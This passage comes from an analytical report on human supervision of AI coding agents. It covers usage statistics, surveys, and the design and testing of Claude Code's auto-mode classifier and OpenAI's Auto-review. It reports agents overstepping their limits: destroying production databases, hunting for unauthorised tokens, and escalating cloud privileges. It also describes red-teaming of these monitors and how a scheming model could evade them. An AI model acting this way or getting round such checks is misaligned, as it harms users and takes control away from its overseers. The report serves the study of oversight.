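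The problem persists with better models. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data.

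Cloud companies have started to treat agents as separate from their operators. AWS previewed separate identities and rule checks for agents at its re:Invent conference in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. A separate identity could let a company give an agent fewer permissions than the engineer who starts it, and require a second signature only for the agent's changes. Railway offers AI tools a dedicated connection with a fixed list of operations and no tokens stored on disk. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true at most for an agent with no other means of accessing Railway.

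PocketOS's agent had another means of access. A separate identity limits an agent only while the agent uses that identity, because a service will normally accept a valid token that belongs to someone else. Developers of coding agents have therefore begun to add classifiers meant to stop agents from using credentials they have found but were not given.

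## How much autonomy people grant to coding agents

Usage records are better evidence of how people supervise agents on an ordinary day, and the companies that run the models hold most of them. News stories about deleted databases can't show this, because those incidents are reported for being unusual.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two datasets. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other businesses' software uses Claude. These calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link them into sessions, so it had to judge each call separately. The other came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions but sees only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

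Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the customers' data, so Claude classified each API call. It estimated from the preceding conversation whether a person was involved, what safeguards the agent had, and how risky the action was. Staff checked these estimates against internal data where they could.

By these estimates, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

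Having a human in the loop "in some way" is much weaker than the review that the supervision premise requires. When staff checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had nobody involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore closer to an upper limit, and roughly 270,000 calls in the sample ran with no visible human involvement. The figure could also be too low, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

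An agent can take a destructive action within the median turn of 45 seconds. PocketOS lost its production database in nine seconds. A longer turn isn't necessarily riskier, since even a 45-minute turn may be harmless if the agent spends it running tests on a copy.

The longest turns did get longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed to it. The company concludes that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

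### Eight thousand irreversible calls

About 8,000 of the 998,481 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible. At the same rate, a billion calls would include about eight million irreversible ones. Even if the rate fell by half while usage grew tenfold, there would be five times as many irreversible calls. Anthropic did not measure how many of the irreversible calls in its sample were mistakes. If one in a thousand were, and the mistakes were serious, the sample would contain about eight serious mistakes and a billion calls would contain about 8,000.

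Because few of the calls are irreversible, people could review only those. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 8,000 calls would take about 67 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for the whole sample. But this works only if software can identify the irreversible calls before they run.

Reversible actions can also do harm, as the 13-hour Cost Explorer outage showed.

The share of calls that are irreversible also differs from the share of jobs that include an irreversible call. If an agent edits and tests files 99 times in each job and then emails a customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every job includes one. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many sequential calls, such as repeated file edits.

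The 73% figure is an average, so it doesn't show how supervision is distributed. Every customer might have a person involved in about three-quarters of its agent's calls, or most agents might have a person involved in every call while the rest have nobody involved at all. In Anthropic's breakdown by difficulty, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement. That fell to 67% for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or autonomously finding ways to exploit unknown security flaws.

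Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Most groups were low-risk. Deploying fixes to live web applications scored 3.6 for risk, and retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4. One group, in which agents planted hidden code to steal API keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest groups were security tests but could not tell them apart from real use. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so the results would not show a single company giving an agent unsupervised control of something dangerous.

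### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

These figures are consistent if experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a search page, and the agent tries to install a new database. If she approves each action, she can refuse the installation at the permission prompt without interrupting the agent. If she has turned the prompts off, she has to notice the installation on her screen and interrupt it.

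Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that regulators should not require people to approve every action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent has the most autonomy when its user is an observer, so a user who moves from approving to watching gives up some control, however closely they watch.

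The supervision premise allows review while an action is happening, so watching an agent can satisfy it, but only if the user is actually looking, understands what the agent is doing, and has time to stop it. Watching may work when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it would not have worked for the single request that deleted PocketOS's data.

People seem to interrupt coding agents mostly to get the work done properly. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic did not list preventing damage among the common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it.

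The comparison between new and experienced users also has weaknesses. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it published averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from typical beginners from the start. The auto-approve and interruption rates are also averages for each experience level, so they don't show whether people interrupted the sessions in which they had turned on auto-approve.

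Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It made 12% of these stops to request missing credentials or access, as the agent at PocketOS should have done. Anthropic counts these questions as a form of oversight. They are useful, but they depend on the model stopping when it should, as Lemkin's code freeze depended on the model obeying it.

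Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined which decisions people made themselves in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. The decision to delete the volume at PocketOS was an execution decision. Each user message set off about ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred.

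The work also moved closer to live systems. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% over those months. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent and nobody is in the conversation. Supervision is probably weakest in such use, which Anthropic says makes up a substantial share of activity.

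### Permission settings in June 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on its users' permission settings in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. These figures measure something different from the earlier ones on auto-approve.

| Period | Figure | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | About 20%, rising to over 40% with experience | Interactive sessions | Full auto-approve in use |
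| June 2026 | 25% | Interactive sessions | Permission checks bypassed from the start |
| June 2026 | 62% | Users | Have at some time bypassed checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands |
| June 2026 | 49.5% | Active command-line users | Have created a rule allowing certain shell commands |

A few heavy users could account for many of the sessions behind the 25% figure, so it does not mean that a quarter of users bypass the checks. The 62% includes people who waived shell prompts once and otherwise approved everything by hand. The "over 40%" applies only to very experienced users, so the first two rows do not show that auto-approval fell between the two periods.

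Many of the rules in the last row permit more than they appear to. A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% have a broad rule like the `python` one, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

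These numbers come from recorded settings, whereas the 73% figure depends on Claude's reading of a conversation. But they don't show how many of the sessions ran in a sandbox, where bypassing the prompts is much less dangerous. Bypassing them outside a sandbox is usually a bad idea. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the flag that disables all prompts as "unsafe in most situations".

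Anthropic also had a reason to publish evidence that people were already skipping permission prompts, because it helped the company argue that an automated check would be safer than manual approval. Anthropic based that argument partly on the fact that users were approving 97% of the prompts.

### Surveys by outside researchers

All of these usage figures come from one company, Anthropic. Two academic surveys in 2026 collected developers' own accounts of how they supervise agents, and the results broadly match Anthropic's finding that developers actively intervene but their approval of agents' actions is patchy.

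*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The seven types included running destructive commands, reading secrets, and changing production settings. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these types without close review. Reviewing the code afterwards would not reveal that the agent had deleted something or read a password.

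Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. This also matters for the recovery premise, because a log can help people discover an error and work out what to restore.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 52.3% said they checked the result afterwards (respondents could choose both). About a fifth approved requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds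 I have to click something".

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither used a representative sample. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, bots and suspiciously fast answers. Their survey is independent of Anthropic, but most respondents were Claude Code users, so we can learn less from it about other companies' products.

### Do deployers have reason to keep control?

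Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that businesses have a commercial reason to keep supervising AI. Because costly mistakes hurt a business, they argue, it will want to see a system work reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the market leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was set to close.

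Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect people to approve every action, because they think reviewers would either start approving actions without checking them or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer monitoring, narrow permissions and systems that let people reverse an agent's actions. The move from approving each action to interrupting the agent is therefore compatible with their view, provided the other controls are in place.

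Some of the evidence supports the limited-autonomy argument. Software engineering, where people can often test work before using it, accounted for nearly half of the API calls in the February study. No other field made up more than a few percent. Most actions were low-risk, and people were giving agents less autonomy than Anthropic thinks the agents could handle. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights.

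Developers' accounts of their own practice fit the argument less well. Wu and colleagues found that the type of work explained only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. If developers matched autonomy to the stakes, the type of work should make a large difference. They did give agents somewhat less freedom in security work than in testing. But developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. So did developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, which suggests that hearing about failures doesn't by itself make people more careful. These developers may use agents more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long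 people had used them.

The incentive is also weaker when the mistake harms someone else. A developer who turns off permission prompts saves time immediately, while customers may suffer much of the harm if something goes wrong, as the car-rental firms did when PocketOS lost their bookings. Narayanan and Kapoor write that companies have often neglected safety when the harm fell on others, and they want regulation to correct this. They also accept that competition could push companies into deploying AI with too little oversight.

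Deployers also need to know how unreliable their agents are. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-authored a paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that succeeds 99 times and then deletes a database looks reliable until the hundredth job, and by then its owner may have turned off the approval prompts. Market pressure should therefore work better against frequent, visible errors than against rare, severe ones such as catastrophes.

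AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the essay's broader claim that concern about safety will make advanced AI slow to spread. Coding agents have spread fast. Wu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow surveys in which the share of developers using them rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. But coding mistakes are relatively easy to catch, so this growth doesn't show how quickly hospitals or power companies will hand over control.

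Vendors also influence how much control users keep, because many never change the default settings. When Anthropic collected the data for its February study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user chose otherwise. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so those users now have to opt in if they want to approve actions themselves.

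## Claude Code: from human approval of each command to an automated check

Anthropic justified the move from permission prompts to auto mode with tests that compared its automated classifier with human reviewers. These tests are directly relevant to the premise that current models act only under close human supervision, because they measured how effective human approval was.

### From option to default, March to November 2026

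Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. The launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), describes the default, a prompt for every file write and shell command, as "purposefully conservative". These prompts meant that users could not start a large task and walk away. Auto mode was for people who had been doing so anyway with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which disables all prompts. Users had to switch auto mode on, and Anthropic still recommended running it in isolated environments.

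All users could choose auto mode from 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, and the change took effect on the Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. Hall (2026) confirmed this the same day in *PSA*. People who had already set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in. Anthropic said this would give their administrators time to review the change.

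On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, on the same three plans, extending the arrangement beyond a tool for programmers. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

By late November, Anthropic had stated that from version 2.1.283 onwards, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise, and with every cloud provider. Administrators can turn auto mode off. Sessions start in Manual mode if they use older models or if the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Manual mode is also the current default for scripts that run Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard. In those scripts, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or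 another program has approved it.

Although Anthropic has changed Claude Code's default, it still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### "Clean up old branches"

Auto mode mainly targets overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). Programmers keep some branches on their own computers and others on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

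Deleting the branches was a plausible reading of a vague request. Nobody had planted an instruction, and the agent had no goal apart from the user's. Such overeager actions are hard to catch because they look like competent work taken one step too far. In another case from the log, an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens it could use. The agent at PocketOS did much the same four weeks after Anthropic published the example.

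Anthropic lists three other reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It might misjudge what an action affects, follow a prompt injection, or be misaligned. The company tuned the check for overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. It said in March that it did not currently see misaligned models pursuing their own goals in practice.

### What happens to a tool call in auto mode

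The engineering article from March and the current documentation together give this sequence:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules, as in Manual mode. But it sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
2. Actions that only read data go ahead, and so do most edits to files inside the project folder. The project's version history usually lets the user inspect and reverse those edits later.
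3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. A fast filter outputs a single yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter flags the call, the classifier processes the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If the decision is to block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

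The request to delete the shared branches reaches the classifier, which should block it because the deletion is destructive and the user's wording was vague. General requests don't count as consent, so Anthropic says a user who wants a force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of a project's history, has to ask for something like "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". For a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even an explicit request doesn't lift the block, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

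The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, which could contain a persuasive excuse (for instance, that the branches were the agent's own), and the tool results, which could contain hostile text from a web page. A separate probe scans those results for prompt injection before the agent processes them.

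The classifier isn't given the agent's prose or the tool results, so if the user never mentioned "job abc123", it can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic tried including that material, but this made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Leaving out the user's messages as well made it miss the fewest overeager actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

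Under this design, a user's written instructions have more force than Jason Lemkin's code freeze, which depended on the agent obeying it. If a user types "don't push", the classifier blocks any push the agent attempts until the user lifts the restriction. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, and it can be lost when Claude Code condenses old messages in a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

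Auto mode also reduces human involvement in ways other than removing permission prompts. It nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, although Anthropic counted such questions as a form of oversight in its February study. When a run reaches the limit on blocked actions, control returns to a person only if one is present. In March, unattended runs ended when they reached this limit, but now they continue without the blocked action.

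Anthropic can also change what counts as risky. In March the default rules blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, because that skips review by colleagues. By November the rules allowed it, though they still blocked force-pushes and pushes that contained secrets. The change may be reasonable, since people who work alone often push to the main branch. But a team that relied on the March rule would have lost that checkpoint in a software update, unless its server also enforced one.

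A team can use an ask rule to require human approval again, but a rule for commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match the same command with an option before `push`.

### Nine misses in 52

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning stage |
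|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduced the number of harmless calls blocked from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000. It also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, so the share of overeager actions that got through more than doubled. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because an agent that stops for one in twelve harmless calls is hardly better than one that asks permission.

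A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases means about nine misses, so one more or one fewer would have changed the rate by about two percentage points. (The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 9% to 30%. The rate for ordinary calls is much more precise because the sample is so large, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

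The interval accounts only for chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the filter and to decide what information to give the classifier. A system usually does somewhat better on the cases its developers tuned it on than on new ones, so the 17% may make this one look slightly better than it is. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), an independent benchmark, is much larger, with 500 scenarios run on four agent products, but it mainly measures how often agents overstep rather than how often Anthropic's classifier stops them.

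In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

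The article described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully read each request. In March, auto mode affected only people who switched it on. To make it the default, Anthropic needed evidence that the ordinary user wasn't reading requests carefully.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

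Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after approving many of them. Anthropic's simplest evidence for it is the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. On its own, this rate proves little, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. OpenAI presents the approval rate of its automated reviewer for Codex, about 99%, as a sign that the reviewer works.

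Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Many of the plan rejections must be about what to build, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger. But it does show that people read plans, which are in ordinary language and arrive when it is still easy to change course. A request to approve a shell command interrupts the work, and the user may not understand the command.

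The best evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they were told was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

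The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six that auto mode let through. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
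| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having these testers review every command that the classifier allowed would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. They refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the commands that it missed. The 5% figure comes from six refusals, which is too few to be sure of the difference.

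The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is much better evidence of fatigue than the 97% figure, because the testers should have refused every one of these commands.

### Eight times as many attempts

The experiment compares what happens to dangerous commands after agents request them. It doesn't measure how many such commands agents request, and auto mode could increase that number by letting agents work longer with fewer interruptions.

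Testers let through 910 dangerous commands, 7.8 times as many as the classifier, which let through 116. The classifier would therefore lose its advantage if auto mode led agents to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands. For example, if a company's agents attempt 100 a month under manual approval, 86 would run at the testers' rate. Under auto mode, only 11 of those 100 would run, and the agents would have to attempt about 784 for 86 to run.

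An eightfold rise looks unlikely for one person doing the same job. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts grow at the same pace as finished work, most of the advantage remains. More worrying, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Removing the prompts lengthens the gaps even if the work stays the same, so Claude is not necessarily running nine times as many commands. But longer uninterrupted runs make new kinds of work possible. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, often has three or four sessions open at once. He started one agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m., and most of its commands that night would never have run under manual approval.

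The break-even point also depends heavily on how many dangerous commands the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches half, auto mode would lose its advantage once agents attempted only four and a half times as many dangerous commands. A reviewer who catches nine in ten already does slightly better than the classifier. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous commands, as it did with the real cases in March, its advantage over the testers falls from nearly eightfold to fivefold.

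The 89% figure is a rate for single commands, and agents rarely stop at one. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent tries another route, which the classifier may miss. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, an agent that made three would succeed at least once about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a rule that stops one attempt will often stop the next.

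### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The testers weren't working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose. A programmer asked to approve deleting her company's database is likely to be more alert than someone paid to complete a session in a test environment. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual, but hardly enough to make up for that. So 13.6% could well be too low for experienced people doing work they care about, though it's hard to guess by how much.

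The choice of commands may also have helped the classifier. Anthropic does not explain how it or the research company picked them. If the commands resembled the categories in the classifier's rules, the classifier had an advantage over people who had never read those rules. The August article also gives no new figure for how often the classifier wrongly blocks harmless calls, which matters because a classifier can catch more dangerous calls by blocking more calls of every kind. Gusto, a payroll software company, found at least one block in about 10% of its session transcripts. Gusto takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure counts justified and mistaken blocks together.

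Anthropic gains from the change because it sells the work its agents do, and an agent that never waits for a person does more of it. The company says auto mode makes its newest models "more practical to leave running for hours".

It also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real use in May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm. The agent had done something as harmful as deleting production data without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

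That comparison wasn't randomised. Auto mode was still optional, and people who chose it may have differed from the rest in skill or in how risky their projects were. The percentages also don't show how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems had flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, for example, auto mode would look slightly worse, with serious harm in 0.72 sessions per 1,000 compared with 0.63 for manual sessions.

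Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. According to Anthropic, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

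Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms the kinds of test and that Anthropic acted on the recommendations, but it gives no rates. It also lists open questions for developers of such monitors, including what counts as a user authorising an action when a task runs for hours or days, which the classifier misjudged in March.

Researchers outside Anthropic can check this only in limited ways. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of systems that restrict agents' permissions, tested auto mode only from inside Claude Code because the classifier's source code isn't public. When the user's message contained the instruction for a test call, auto mode allowed every call. That is roughly what a system that defers to the user should do, but it also means that users who paste in instructions without reading them may be consenting to whatever they contain.

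Simon Willison, a software developer who has long written about the security of AI agents, agreed the day after the announcement that auto mode was plainly better than constantly asking people for approval. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) wrote that an outside researcher claimed to get past it in most attempts. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm, which would rely on the access premise and much less on review.

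### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review, a second agent that reviews Codex's requests to leave its sandbox, a month after auto mode. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report the same habits among OpenAI's staff as Anthropic found among its users. A sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one person had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

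In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the sandbox and its limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes.

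In Claude Code, the sandbox is a separate feature that users can combine with auto mode. Without the sandbox, a command that the classifier wrongly allows can reach anything the user's account can. In Codex, the reviewer doesn't check commands that stay inside the sandbox, but the sandbox limits the damage they can do.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of a small set of real ones, but the companies used different tests, so the figures don't establish which system is better. Both companies published results that favour their own product, and both state limits. The OpenAI team had found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands and did not expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

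They also warn against treating Auto-review as protection from scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic is more hopeful, arguing that auto mode can still catch a model that conceals its reasoning if the action itself breaks a rule. These claims are compatible. A classifier can stop a misaligned agent from deleting a database, but it is much less likely to detect a subtle flaw the agent has written into ordinary code, since edits inside the project folder mostly skip the check.

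### Did auto mode weaken human supervision?

Approving each command by hand can still help a careful reviewer. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Vorwerck quotes his reason: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." A less experienced colleague who accepts the default won't do this, and so loses a prompt that might have helped with the riskiest work.

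Most users probably didn't review commands as Kunsman did. A quarter of interactive sessions in June began with the permission checks bypassed, and those users gain a check if they switch to auto mode. People who clicked through the prompts also gain a check, unless the August experiment is badly misleading. Even if real users are three times as alert as the testers, they would still let through well over half of all dangerous commands. So auto mode mostly exposes how weak the supervision premise already was. A person was supposed to review each command, but a large share of those reviews would have stopped very little.

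The premise that models act only under close human supervision is nevertheless weaker now, because the default mode is designed to run without it. Watching the agent, which Anthropic recommended in February as better oversight than approving each action, is also becoming less common. At Garner Health, a healthcare company that made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, the manager of platform engineering told Vorwerck that staff "don't have to monitor their agents for hours on end anymore". If the automated check misses a command it should have blocked, nobody may notice until someone looks at the finished work, because the command won't appear on the list of blocked actions.

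Replacing the person with a classifier also makes the review somewhat less independent. A tired programmer is a poor reviewer, but she doesn't share the agent's training. Auto mode's classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so one Claude model often reviews another. If Anthropic's training gave both the same blind spot, the classifier could approve a harmful action by the agent. Hiding the agent's prose from the classifier keeps the agent from justifying its actions, but it doesn't remove a shared blind spot. None of the published tests measures this kind of failure, which is the most important kind to rule out if the limited-autonomy argument is to hold.

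Human approval still seems worth having where the decisions are easy to understand and few enough that a person has a fair chance of reading each request. Zhou and the manager at Garner both keep a person in charge of what their agents send to colleagues. Claude Duet, a personal agent Anthropic launched in October, similarly needs the user's approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*.

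An agent's access remains a problem whether a person or a classifier reviews its actions. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, where it is the default for everyone. In one, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier stopped both, but the agents already had enough access to attempt these actions, so a single error by the classifier could have let either one proceed.

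## Agents that operate a web browser

Coding agents mostly change files, and a programmer can often keep a copy. A browser agent acts on other people's websites, where it might order groceries, answer an email or update a customer's record. Its users need no technical training, and the accounts they let it use are usually their own. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that browser agents had not yet become mainstream.

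### One screenshot at a time

A browser agent runs in the same kind of loop as a coding agent, but it works from screenshots. The model receives the user's request, a history of recent actions and a screenshot of the browser, then outputs one proposed action, such as a click at a certain point or some text to type. It receives a new screenshot after each action until it reports that it has finished. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* gives these inputs and outputs for Google's model, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents work in much the same way. Some agents also read a page's text directly, which helps because models can misread images. OpenAI reports in its *Operator System Card* (2025) that its first browser agent garbled API keys when it copied them from screenshots.

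An agent asked for a pair of running shoes might search, open a shop's page, pick a size, add the shoes to the cart and go to the checkout. A coding agent's shell command usually shows what it will do, but the same click can open a menu on one page and place an order on another. A rule that blocks commands by their wording is therefore little use here, and a person or another model has to work out what the click would do.

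### A signed-in browser

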